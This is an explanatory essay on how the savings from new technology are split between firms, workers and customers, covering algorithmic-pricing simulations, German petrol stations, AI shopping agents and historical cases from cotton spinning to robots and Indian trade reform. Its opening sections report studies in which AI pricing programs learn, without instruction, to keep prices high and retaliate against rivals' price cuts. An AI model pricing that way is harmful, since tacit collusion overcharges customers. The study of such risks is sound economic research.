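Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs would learn this behavior on their own. Their programs use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation and adjusts the scores according to the profit that follows. There are 15 possible prices, and a situation consists of the two prices charged in the previous period, so the table has 15 × 15 ×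 15 = 3,375 entries. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest score. Nobody instructs the programs to cooperate, and they cannot communicate.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulated markets for each setting. On a scale where competitive profit is 0% and monopoly profit is 100%, the sellers' profits ended up between 70% and 90%, depending on how the sellers learned. In the setting that the study examined most closely, the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. When one seller's cost was half of the other's, the figure was still 76%, so a cost advantage, which the first adopter of AI also has, did not restore competition.

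High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's total profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% or 4%. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not retaliate, they priced almost competitively.

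It is less clear whether real sellers could learn this way. At one typical setting, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or 97 years at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) shows that more advanced programs can learn similar behavior much faster, although only in some runs. High prices may not require retaliation. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), simpler systems that estimate demand incorrectly and then choose the price that looks most profitable also end up charging more than the competitive price. For instance, a system that ignores its rivals' prices can underestimate how many customers a price cut would attract.

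Other pricing programs compete prices down. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had pairs of programs sell identical products. With standard learning methods, most markets ended close to the competitive price. Language models kept prices high when they chose a price every period and received the full price history, including the rival's prices. They moved towards competition when they received only a summary of their own past profits and set a range of prices for the next 25 or 50 periods. A regulator would therefore learn little from knowing only which model a firm uses.

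### A simulated cost cut

Unlike those experiments, *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, 2026) lowered the sellers' costs partway through. It used two Q-learning sellers. After training, the programs stopped learning, and 1,000 periods later each seller's marginal cost fell from 1.00 to 0.70. When both sellers had up-to-date information and could change prices every period, one seller's average price fell by 55.6% of the cost cut and the other's by 44.0%, so customers received roughly half of the saving on each unit.

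Under the study's demand curve, sellers who each charged the best competitive price would have lowered it from 1.50 to 1.20, passing on the entire saving. A cartel that maximized joint profit would have lowered its price from 1.95 to 1.80, passing on half. The simulated sellers' response resembled the cartel's, but this may be a coincidence, because prices could move only in steps of 0.15 and the cost cut was just two steps.

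The result is weak evidence about real markets for other reasons too. Tadigotla tried only one size of cost cut for these sellers, so the study doesn't show whether pass-through would have been the same with a larger or smaller one. The sellers are artificial, and no AI company is known to price this way. In 882 of the 960 simulated markets, prices were still changing late in the test. Tadigotla doesn't claim to have shown collusion.

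### Margins at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce that they use it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

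Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, for example because their managers expect margins to rise anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of adopters within its brand, assuming that head offices encourage or subsidize the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report in a summary of the study that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, but Assad and colleagues found no increase if only some did. Margins also did not rise at adopting stations with no local competitor, which should also have gained if the software had merely been better at judging demand.

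These are percentages of the margin, so for a station that earned 8 cents a litre, the increases would be about 1 cent and 3 cents. Where all stations had adopted the software, they also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This fits the retaliation in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, although Clark and Ershov note that nobody knows whether neighboring stations used the same software. The study also didn't measure pass-through, so it can't show that stations would keep more of the savings when their costs fall.

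Germany publishes petrol prices in real time, which makes it unusually easy for software to track competitors. There is similar evidence from elsewhere. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on Amazon sellers whose repricing looked like tacit collusion, and other work in which faster pricing technology raised every seller's prices even when only some sellers had it. But most research on the subject covers markets with two sellers, and both theory and laboratory experiments suggest that high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers.

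### Which firms use AI pricing, and personalized prices

In the US, AI pricing is still uncommon and used mainly by large companies. The San Francisco Fed measures its adoption by the share of advertised pricing jobs that require AI skills, which rose from 0.12% in 2010 to 3% in 2025. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, a Kansas City Fed bulletin, find that firms that were larger in 2010 were much more likely to adopt it later, probably because the upfront cost is high. When the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs rises by one percentage point, its sales grow by just over 1%, its employment by nearly 3% and its markup by 0.3%. A markup of 1.25 would become about 1.254. It is uncertain whether AI pricing causes these changes, since firms that are already growing may also be more likely to hire AI specialists.

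Adams and colleagues attribute part of the gain to price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices according to what they are willing to pay. This can keep a cost saving from reaching customers at all. For example, a tax firm might have no close competitor, with half its potential clients willing to pay up to $100 for a return and the other half up to $85. When a return costs the firm $80, it earns most by charging $100 and serving only the first group. When the cost falls to $60, it earns more by charging everyone $85, so the first group saves $15. If software can tell the two groups apart, the firm can charge one $100 and the other $85. More people get their returns done, but they all pay the most they were willing to pay, so the firm keeps all the gains. Competitors can change this outcome by using the same information to offer the $100 clients a lower price.

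### Could AI shopping agents lower prices?

Buyers can also use AI agents to compare prices. In Albrecht and Whitmeyer's example from the previous section, 60% of customers compare prices, and customers receive $12 of a $20 saving. If agents raised the share who compare prices to 90%, customers would receive $18. An agent can also check every seller and notice a difference of a few cents, which would give sellers less reason to ignore small savings.

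Shoppers are starting to use such tools. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, cite a 693% increase in visits to US retail websites from AI tools in the 2025 holiday season, from a modest base. But their theoretical model shows that better access to products doesn't always lower prices. An assistant may show some shoppers a mid-quality product beside a cheaper one, and show others the same product beside a better one. The mid-quality product's seller has to charge everyone the same price, so a cut that wins the first group reduces its revenue from the second. It may instead give up the first group and charge more. Compared with shopping without AI, prices fall when the platform sells the best and worst of three products, but can rise when it sells the best two. In the second case, even an agent that chooses perfectly for the shopper can raise prices.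 The model sets production costs to zero, so it doesn't address how much of a cost saving sellers pass on to shoppers.

Sellers may also adapt to an agent's mistakes. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, simulated two subscription sellers that could raise their monthly price and make their fees harder to compare. A language model with a calculator chose the best offer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for one that received verified total prices. The calculator was better for the customer when the offers were fixed. When the sellers adapted their prices and fee formats to the buyer, the customer's worst-case gain was 33 units with the calculator and 53 with the verified totals. The model with the calculator made fewer mistakes, but the pattern of those mistakes gave sellers more opportunity to profit from high prices. The worst-case ranking is uncertain, because it sometimes reversed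 when Ning repeated the calculation on resampled scenarios.

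## Who gained first when cotton, cars and farms were mechanized?

It is easier to judge how long early profits last from completed episodes, such as British cotton spinning, Ford's Model T and American corn growing. Most pioneers who succeeded made exceptional profits for a time, and buyers of yarn and cars soon paid much less. Workers' pay had little to do with how fast prices fell.

### Cotton prices and Arkwright's patents

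Before the 1770s, women spun most of Britain's yarn by hand in their cottages. Richard Arkwright patented a spinning machine, the water frame, in 1769, and Samuel Crompton's mule followed a decade later. Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution* uses the account books of three firms to trace how prices and profits changed after these inventions.

The price of fine yarn fell the most. A pound of the grade called count 100 cost 532 pence in the late 1780s and 104 pence ten years later. Coarse weft yarn (the thread that runs across the cloth) cost 33 pence in both 1769 and the late 1780s, because the first machines did little to lower its cost. By the mid-1820s it cost 10 pence.

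There is no direct record of spinning costs in these years, but the gap between the price of yarn and the price of the raw cotton in it had to cover both costs and profit. For one piece of standard printing cloth, that gap fell from 31.5 shillings in 1782–85 to 8.2 in 1796–1800 and 2.7 in 1811–15, adjusted for inflation. Most of the drop must reflect lower costs, but some probably came from the pioneers losing their profit, and it isn't possible to separate the two from these prices alone.

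Arkwright and his partners earned large profits for more than a decade under patent protection. Competitors challenged the patent and copied the machine, so prices and profits were already falling when the patent lapsed in the early 1780s. In 1785 a court cancelled Arkwright's second patent, on machines that prepared cotton for spinning. Two years later the industry asked the government for help against Indian cloth, some of which sold for 20% less than British firms' break-even price. An industry that wants protection has reason to understate its profits, but the surviving accounts don't show exceptional profits either.

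| Firm | Business | Years | Average yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardwell and Birley | Hand weaving | 1777–1809 | 12.5% on capital, or 11.4% after paying the partners for managing |
| Samuel Greg | Water-frame spinning | 1797–1815 | 18.8% on capital, or 10% to 13% after management and depreciation |
| William Gray and Sons | Mule spinning | 1801–1810 | A loss of £261, before counting some interest paid to the family |

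Lenders to these firms typically received 5%. Harley considers the firms' extra return ordinary for such a risky business. Cardwell and Birley, for example, lost 10% in 1793 and made 45% in 1795. None of the three firms pioneered machine spinning, so their accounts show what later entrants earned. The three also survived when many others failed, so the industry's average return was probably lower.

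The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues instead that secrecy and a shortage of capital kept rivals out, so the new factories earned extra profits until 1840 or 1850. Harley replies that prices fell too soon for extra profits to last that long. Greg's mill also wasn't short of capital. In September 1810 it had £69,047 in the bank, two thirds of its total assets.

### The handloom weavers' golden age

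Weavers still had to turn the cheaper yarn into cloth by hand. Between 1782–85 and 1796–1800, the yarn in Harley's standard piece of cloth became 22.9 shillings cheaper, but the cloth became only 18.1 shillings cheaper. About a fifth of the saving on yarn went to the weavers and the merchants who employed them. By 1826–30 the price of the cloth had fallen slightly more than the price of the yarn, so buyers were getting the whole saving. The early figures are uncertain. *Factory costs, market prices, and Indian calicos* (1999), a comment on Harley's series, distinguishes factory costs from full market prices in the years 1779 to 1798.

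Handloom weavers' pay rose and fell with their scarcity. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that a weaver earned 75 pence a week in 1770, 276 pence in 1805 and 75 pence again in 1830. At the peak, weavers earned two or three times as much as a labourer, according to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016). The extra pay was a rent in the sense used here, because in 1770 people had been willing to weave for about a labourer's wage.

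Competition removed the weavers' rent much as it had removed Arkwright's. Their pay began to fall while their number was still growing, from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, as people from other trades became weavers. War also disrupted exports. Power looms became important only in the 1820s, and by 1850 just 43,000 handloom weavers remained.

Allen argues that hand weavers' high pay led to the power loom. The first commercial model, from 1803, sent the shuttle across the cloth 35 times a minute, averaged over working time, while a good hand weaver managed 65. The power loom was profitable only because hand weaving had become so expensive. If weavers had earned a labourer's wage, a power loom would have needed a speed of about 64 crossings a minute to be worth buying, which manufacturers didn't reach until 1822. Workers who capture part of an early surplus may therefore give employers a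 reason to automate their jobs next.

The women who had spun by hand had no period of prosperity. Factory yarn became so cheap that they stopped spinning, and their families had to live on the husband's earnings.

### Engels' pause

Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that, across the whole British economy, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Profits grew from about 20% of national income in the late 18th century to over 40% in the middle of the 19th, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to over 20%. In the 60 years after 1840, real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

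Cotton was the most mechanized industry in the country, and its prices had fallen steeply by 1800. The figures above could still describe a 60-year transition in which owners kept the savings while prices stayed high. But if slow pass-through caused the pause, it must have happened in industries with much smaller savings to pass on.

Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. New methods made workers more productive only if the economy also had more machines, houses and city streets. Allen estimates that in 1810 the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was about 0.2, which means that when wages rose by 10% relative to the cost of capital, employers raised capital per worker by only about 2%. Capital was therefore in great demand and earned a high return. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about 20% of their income and landlords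 14%, so the country could add capital only as profits and rents grew. By mid-century it had enough capital, and wages began to rise with output. When Allen removes population growth from his model, the pause disappears, because there are fewer new workers to equip and house.

Other historians blame the pause on expensive food. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Allen considers these events incidental because his model reproduces the pause without them. That is weak evidence, since a model can fit the past while leaving out something that mattered. Allen also set the model to match estimated income shares for 1770 and 1860, and the 1860 estimate is now disputed.

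Crafts recalculated the figures with a price index for the whole of British output, which wasn't available in 2009. Allen's method should have given a rise in output per worker of 39%, not 46%, and Allen's own cost-of-living index gives a rise in real wages of 18%, not 12%. The more important correction concerns which prices to use. To see how well workers live, one divides their wages by the price of what they buy. To find their share of national income, one has to divide by the price of what they produce:

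labor share = (money wage / price of output) / output per worker

British workers produced cotton cloth, which was becoming much cheaper, but spent much of their pay on food. The two measures of wages therefore diverge in Crafts's figures (1770 = 100).

| Year | Output per worker | Wages relative to what workers bought | Wages relative to what they produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
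| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |

By 1830 workers could buy only 14% more than in 1770, though output per worker had risen by 25%. Yet on these figures, labor's share of national income was almost the same in 1840 (59%) as in 1770 (61%), after falling to 56% in 1800. Profits did rise from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but almost entirely at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%.

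Some of the missing gain went to foreign buyers. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports fell by 44% relative to the price of imports. Much of the saving in cotton did reach customers, but many of them were foreign, and cloth was only a small part of what a British worker needed.

Historians also disagree about the wages themselves. Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, while Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35%. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf argue that estimates based on day wages are too low for this period because nobody knows how many days people worked, so they use the pay of workers hired by the year. Allen replies to Clark that real wage growth still paused, though less sharply, when measured with Clark's price index. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher series. If either is right, workers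 did better than even Crafts believes.

Allen's best defense is that the labor share also fell in current prices, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, so relative prices can't be the whole explanation. But that calculation uses older estimates of national income. Crafts's version is more convincing because it uses newer data and measures the labor share with the appropriate prices. Living standards lagged behind output, but food prices and population growth probably explain more of the lag than slow price cuts by owners. The gains to share were also smaller than the famous inventions suggest. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13% of the workforce.

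### Ford's price cuts and the five-dollar day

Henry Ford's company had much less competition than the cotton spinners, but it cut its prices anyway. Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, describe how it grew. In 1908 it made 10,607 cars, about a tenth of the market. It then decided to build a single design, the Model T, from parts so precise that workers no longer had to file them to fit. By 1913 it was making 248,307 cars a year and sold 96% of all cars priced at $600 or less. (That share partly reflects the choice of market, since few rivals could build a car so cheaply. Ford made about half of all American cars.)

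Ford's annual profits averaged 118% of its tangible assets, such as plant and stock, over the five years to March 1913, before it installed its first moving assembly line that April. Profit was about 31% of sales. At that margin, a $600 car cost the company about $414.

Over the years Ford lowered the price of its cars from $900 to $440 and then to $360, according to StudyBuddyPro's summary of *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* The last price, set in 1916, was less than the company had spent to make a $600 car a few years earlier. Customers therefore received a large part of the saving while Ford still dominated the market.

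As the earlier examples showed, even a monopolist passes on part of a saving. Ford had another reason to cut prices, because each cut brought in buyers who could not have afforded a car before, and larger output made each car cheaper to build. In court testimony quoted in Kawaguchi (2014), Ford confirmed that he had described the policy as "less profit on each car, but more cars". He had added that the company would still get all the profit it ought to make.

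John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of Ford Motor Company, sued in 1916 after Henry Ford cut the dividend, and the Michigan Supreme Court ordered a large payout. Ford told the court that he wanted to benefit the public. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, argues that he needed the money for a giant new factory and for wages, both of which protected the company's monopoly, but couldn't admit this without offending workers and buyers.

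In January 1914, after years of extraordinary profits at his company, Ford set a minimum wage of $5 a day, which doubled the pay of most of his workers. If 14,000 workers each received an extra $2.50 on 300 days a year, the raise cost about $10.5 million a year, or $42 for each car made in 1913. By comparison, the price cut from $440 to $360 saved each buyer $80.

The company had no shortage of applicants at the old wage, so economists have looked for other reasons for the raise. Raff and Summers argue that higher pay made workers more productive, an idea known as the efficiency wage. In 1913 Ford had hired 50,448 people to keep an average workforce of 13,623, and 10% of workers were absent on a typical day. Productivity and profits both rose after the raise. But workers could learn most jobs within minutes, so replacing someone shouldn't have cost much, and Raff and Summers conclude that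 Ford was probably also sharing some of its rent with workers. Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, finds the efficiency-wage explanation implausible and attributes the raise to the threat of collective action. Roe adds that a radical union, the Industrial Workers of the World, was trying to organize Ford's workers, and that an associate remembered Henry Ford saying the $5 wage would beat the union.

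If Raff is right, workers got a share because they could stop the assembly line. The workers who got it were mostly not the ones whose skills the new methods had made unnecessary. In 1910 about two thirds of Ford's workers were foremen or skilled mechanics. Four years later most were recent immigrants doing simple, repetitive tasks.

### Cochrane's treadmill and hybrid corn

Farmers, unlike Ford, have no influence over their prices. Willard Cochrane, an American agricultural economist, argued in *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958) that new technology therefore puts them on a treadmill. As in CORE Econ's cloth trade, the first to adopt a new method profit until others follow, output rises and the price falls. The remaining farmers then have to adopt the method just to limit their losses.

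An invented example shows how this could leave even the adopters worse off. Each farm harvests 1,000 bushels and sells them for $1 each. A new seed raises the harvest by 10% but costs each farm $20 more. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so suppose the price has to fall by 20% before buyers take the extra grain.

| | Harvest (bushels) | Price | Costs | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
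| Every farm, before the new seed | 1,000 | $1.00 | $900 | $100 |
| The first adopter | 1,100 | $1.00 | $920 | $180 |
| An adopter once nearly all have the seed | 1,100 | $0.80 | $920 | −$40 |
| The last farm without it | 1,000 | $0.80 | $900 | −$100 |

The seed improves a farm's income by $80 at the old price and by $60 at the new one, so a farm is better off adopting it at either price. Yet farmers as a group would have been better off if nobody had invented it, because the price falls by 20 cents a bushel and the cost by only about 6. Consumers therefore gain more than the seed saves. The price recovers only when some farms give up and their land goes out of production or into other crops. In the earlier example with four firms, by contrast, each firm still made more than before once all of them had adopted, because they could restrict their output.

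Hybrid corn is the best-known case to compare with this theory. Breeders produced it by crossing inbred lines, and it yielded about 15% more than older varieties. In *Hybrid Corn: An Exploration in the Economics of Technological Change* (1957), Zvi Griliches found that its use spread along an S-shaped curve in each state, and faster where it was more profitable. In the late 1930s, Iowa farmers increased its share of their corn land from about 10% to about 90% in roughly four years. Farmers in parts of the South started planting it about a decade later, largely because seed companies first had to develop varieties suited to the local climate and then find it worthwhile to sell them there.

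This supports the first half of Cochrane's account. Farmers adopted hybrid corn because it paid, and an Iowa farmer's lead over the neighbors lasted only a few harvests. The second half is harder to test because the government began supporting corn prices in 1933, drought destroyed much of the crop in 1934 and 1936, and wartime demand later raised prices. Griliches also didn't follow the incomes of late adopters. In a second study, published in 1958, he estimated that by 1955 each dollar spent on hybrid corn research was returning at least $7 a year to society. That figure is the total gain and doesn't show how farmers, seed companies and consumers divided it.

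The longer record is ambiguous too. The number of American farms fell from 6.8 million in 1935 to about 2 million today, which fits the treadmill theory. But many people left farming because factories and offices paid better, and their demand for workers also pushed up farm wages in the 1940s. By the 1990s, the average farm household earned at least as much as other households, largely from jobs outside farming. In *The Treadmill Revisited* (1996), Cochrane and Richard Levins revised the theory, arguing that farmers who rent land bid against each other for it, so the gain from a new method ends up with landowners. This resembles Schumpeter's example of the planter who switches to cotton.

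### What the three cases have in common

The pioneer's profit lasted longest where the method was hardest to copy. Arkwright had a patent and made large profits for more than ten years. Ford's competitors needed years to reproduce his production system. An Iowa corn grower's neighbors could order the same seed from the same company. A firm that rents a standard AI model is most like the corn grower, though its customers may take longer to notice the saving than grain prices take to reflect it.

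How producers and workers fared afterwards depended on how much more people bought at the lower price. Sales of cloth and cars grew so much that weaving and car-making employed many more people for years, even though each unit needed less labor at some stage of production. Food sales grew much less, so mechanized farming needed fewer people. The workers who gained most had some bargaining power, the weavers because their skill was scarce and Ford's workers because they could disrupt production.

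These cases are famous because the savings were large and the methods spread, so they probably overstate what a typical pioneer earned. Edmund Cartwright spent about £30,000 on the first power looms, never built a profitable one, and received £10,000 in compensation from Parliament. Crompton never made a fortune from the spinning mule. Hundreds of American carmakers failed while Ford grew rich. The average early profit among everyone who tried was much smaller than the famous winners' profits and may have been negative.

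These cases also show larger and faster savings than usual. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, the same year as Arkwright's water frame. Early engines burned so much coal that, according to Crafts, steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Steam's largest effect came after 1850, about a century after the patent.

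## Who gained from computers, robots and cheaper imported inputs?

The stories of Arkwright and Ford show how much a pioneer can earn, but not how much innovators usually keep. Economists have estimated that share for the whole US economy, and have followed thousands of firms as they bought computers and robots or gained access to cheaper imported materials. Customers seem to have received most of the gain in the long run, but large firms often kept a good part of it in the first years, especially where no new competitor appeared.

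### Nordhaus's estimate of what innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, an NBER summary of the paper, suggests that investors in the technology boom of the late 1990s may have overestimated how much innovators could keep. Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that the innovators' share was tiny.

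Between 1948 and 2001, productivity in US businesses outside farming rose a great deal, but profits above an ordinary return on capital stayed very small. From this, Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first collect about 7% of the savings from an innovation. He judged that this profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors catch up.

To see how 7% becomes 2.2%, suppose an innovation saves $1 a year forever. The innovator gets 7 cents in the first year and less each year after that, while the saving itself continues. A discount rate of 9% a year, which makes distant money count for less, roughly reproduces Nordhaus's result:

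innovator's share = 7% × 9 / (9 + 20) ≈ 2.2%

Nordhaus's estimate compares a temporary profit with a permanent saving, so even a large early profit can look small. A firm that kept its entire saving for three months and nothing afterwards would also get about 2.2%. If it kept everything for five years, its share would be 36%. The estimate therefore makes it unlikely that typical innovators keep most of their savings for years, but they could still make large profits in the first few months.

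The 7% is innovators' initial share, but it depends on how fast their profits are assumed to decay. The data show only the total profit from all past innovations, so faster decay would imply a larger initial share. If profits shrank by 38% a year, the rate at which Fama and French found that unusual profitability fades, the initial share would be about 13%.

Transfers between firms also don't show up in economy-wide profits. In the earlier example with four firms, the first adopter gained partly at its rivals' expense, and how much it made can't be worked out from a figure for the whole economy. That figure also averages innovations nobody could own, such as a better warehouse layout, together with patented drugs that earned their makers billions.

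### Computers raised productivity but not their users' profits

Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1996), in *Productivity without Profit?*, studied spending on information technology by 370 large firms. They estimated that computers substantially increased output and value for consumers, but that firms that spent more on computers did not earn unusually high profits.

We would expect this result if every firm in an industry bought the same machines. A bank that installed computers could process payments more cheaply, but so could its competitors. However, Hitt and Brynjolfsson looked for higher profits at firms that spent more on computers, so they could have missed a gain that nearly all large firms shared.

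*The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* (Brynjolfsson, 1996) estimated the consumer value. As computers became cheaper, buyers who had once paid a high price for computing power gained the difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay. Four versions of this calculation put the net gain in 1987 at $50 billion to $70 billion, and Brynjolfsson concluded that spending on information technology created about three times its cost in value. But most of these buyers were businesses. Their gain reached households only if competition made them pass it on, and the main evidence that they did is that their profits did not rise.

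The companies that sold the technology had very different profit margins. Dell's accounts for the financial year 2000 show an operating profit of about 9% of revenue. Microsoft had slightly less revenue but kept almost half of it as operating profit.

Personal computers were easy to imitate because any assembler could buy the same processors and disk drives as Dell and build machines that ran the same programs. When parts became cheaper or faster, competition soon forced assemblers to pass the improvement on to buyers.

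An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so competition between identical programs would have pushed their price close to zero. Copyright prevented that competition by forcing rivals to write their own programs. Customers who switched to a rival's program had to convert files, retrain staff and perhaps give up other programs that ran only with the old one. The large fixed cost of writing software explains a high gross margin, but not Microsoft's operating margin, which is calculated after subtracting development costs. Some of the profit may have been a reward for risk, since many software companies failed.

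Prices fell fastest where a buyer could easily get the same thing from someone else. That wasn't true of all hardware. Competitors found Intel's processors hard to match, for example, and the company's operating margin in 2000 was about 31%.

### Robots in Spain and France

An industrial robot is a programmable machine that can do several physical jobs, such as welding, painting and packing. Because some firms bought robots and others didn't, researchers can compare the two groups directly.

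*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to buy robots, so simply comparing firms with and without robots would have exaggerated the benefit. The study therefore compared how adopters and other firms changed over time, and gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand.

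Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. They used a government survey, customs records, tax files and robot sellers' client lists to identify 598 that bought robots. These firms made up 1% of the sample but employed 20% of all manufacturing workers. The study compared them with other firms in the same industry and area, allowing for differences in initial size and productivity.

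| Change at firms that adopted robots, relative to other firms | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Output up 20–25% within four years | Value added up 20% |
| Employment | Up 10% | Hours up 11% |
| Labor's share | Down 5 to 7 percentage points | Down 4.3 percentage points |
| Average pay | No change | Up 0.9% per hour |

(Value added is revenue minus the cost of materials and services bought from other firms. The Spanish figure for labor is its share of costs, and the French one is its share of value added.)

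These firms employed more workers but hardly raised their pay. In France, value added per hour rose by about 9.5% and hourly pay by 0.9%, or about a tenth as much. Acemoglu and colleagues note that when a firm becomes more productive for other reasons, such as getting a patent, pay usually rises by about a third as much as productivity. Even the 0.9% increase disappears when larger firms are given more weight.

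Suppose a French firm had value added of €100 million and paid €70 million of it to workers. With the average changes in the table, value added rises to €120 million and labor's share falls from 70% to 65.7%. Workers receive about €79 million, and the amount left for everyone else rises from €30 million to €41 million. The firm has to pay for the robots out of the extra €11 million, so not all of it is rent. Neither study shows how much remains after that.

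Customers received part of the saving, as prices fell at French exporters that adopted robots. But a French firm's employment fell by 2.5% when robot users' share of its competitors' sales rose by 10 percentage points. Combining adopters' job gains with competitors' losses, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the average spread of robots in their sample reduced an industry's employment by 3.2%. *Robots and firms*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU, reports that Spanish companies without robots lost 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of industry sales rose from zero to half.

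These findings fit the stage in the four-firm example when only one firm has the new method. The adopter grows and its rivals shrink, so looking only at adopters makes automation seem better for workers than it is. The French study also can't rule out that adopters would have grown anyway, since firms that expect to expand have more reason to buy robots.

### Markups at the largest European firms

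Unlike those two studies, *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms* (Südekum, Stiebale and Woessner, 2020) measured markups. It covered manufacturers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland and Sweden from 2004 to 2013, and compared five-year changes in industries where the number of robots grew quickly with those in industries where it grew slowly.

When an industry doubled its robots, markups rose by about 3% at the tenth of firms that already had the highest markups and fell by about 1.4% to 2.3% at the bottom 80% of firms. The average markup didn't change significantly.

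The pattern again resembles the example of the four firms. When one of them adopted the new method, the price fell from 52 to 48, even for customers who bought only from its rivals. The adopter's markup rose from 1.3 to 2.4 because its cost had halved, while its rivals' markups fell from 1.3 to 1.2.

The fall in markups at ordinary firms is better established than the rise at the top. When Südekum and colleagues used a more flexible description of how firms produce, the rise disappeared but most of the fall remained. They also predicted each industry's robot numbers from installations in other countries, in case firms' success was leading to robot purchases rather than the reverse. The estimated rise at the top was then too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Their data also show only how many robots each industry had, not which firms owned them.

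Labor's share of sales fell in these industries because sales moved towards large firms, not because the typical firm paid out a smaller share. Large firms spend about 16% of their revenue on labor, compared with 28% at the smallest firms. In France, by contrast, the labor share at firms that adopted robots fell after they bought them, and it had not been low beforehand.

Large firms gain more partly because robots involve fixed costs. In the model in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Firooz, Liu and Wang, 2025), these costs make larger, more productive firms more likely to automate. This is consistent with the French data, in which about 13% of firms in the top 1% of their industry by sales bought robots, but almost none of the smallest fifth did.

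### Indian manufacturers and cheaper inputs

A firm decides whether to automate, so it is hard to separate the effect of lower costs from everything else that made the firm invest. Governments set tariffs, however, so a cut in the tariff on steel lowers a bicycle maker's costs even if its managers do nothing.

India lowered its tariffs sharply after an economic crisis in 1991. *Prices, Markups, and Trade Reform* (De Loecker, Goldberg and colleagues, 2016) examines the prices of about 1,400 products made by nearly 2,000 mostly large manufacturers. Between 1989 and 1997, the average tariff fell by 62 percentage points on the goods these firms sold and by 24 points on their inputs.

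Firms report their prices but not their marginal costs, so the researchers inferred the costs from a relationship that holds when a firm minimizes its costs:

markup = percentage rise in output from 1% more materials / materials' share of revenue

For example, if using 1% more materials raises output by 0.8% and materials cost 60% of revenue, the markup is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. That is close to the median markup in the Indian data. Dividing the price by the markup gives the marginal cost.

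On average, the reforms reduced marginal costs by 31% but prices by only 18%. The table below uses the study's estimates and the average tariff cuts to separate the effect of cheaper inputs from that of more competition. All figures are approximate percentages.

| | Cheaper inputs | Competition from imported products | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | −28 | −3 | −31 |
| Markup | +19 | −7 | +13 |
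| Price | −8 | −10 | −18 |

The reform gave firms cheaper inputs, which lowered their costs by 28% but their prices by only 8%. It also exposed them to competition from imports, which hardly affected costs but lowered prices by a further 10%, more than half of the total fall.

Some of these figures are imprecise. The 13% rise in markups has a standard error of 12, so it could be zero. The evidence for low pass-through is stronger when the researchers relate each product's price directly to its cost. They find that a 10% fall in marginal cost goes with a 3% to 4% fall in price. A product with the median markup sells for 134 rupees if it costs 100 to make. Saving 10 rupees on that cost would lower the price by about 4 or 5. Pass-through as defined here is therefore between 0.4 and 0.55, close to the one half that theory predicts for a monopolist with a straight demand curve.

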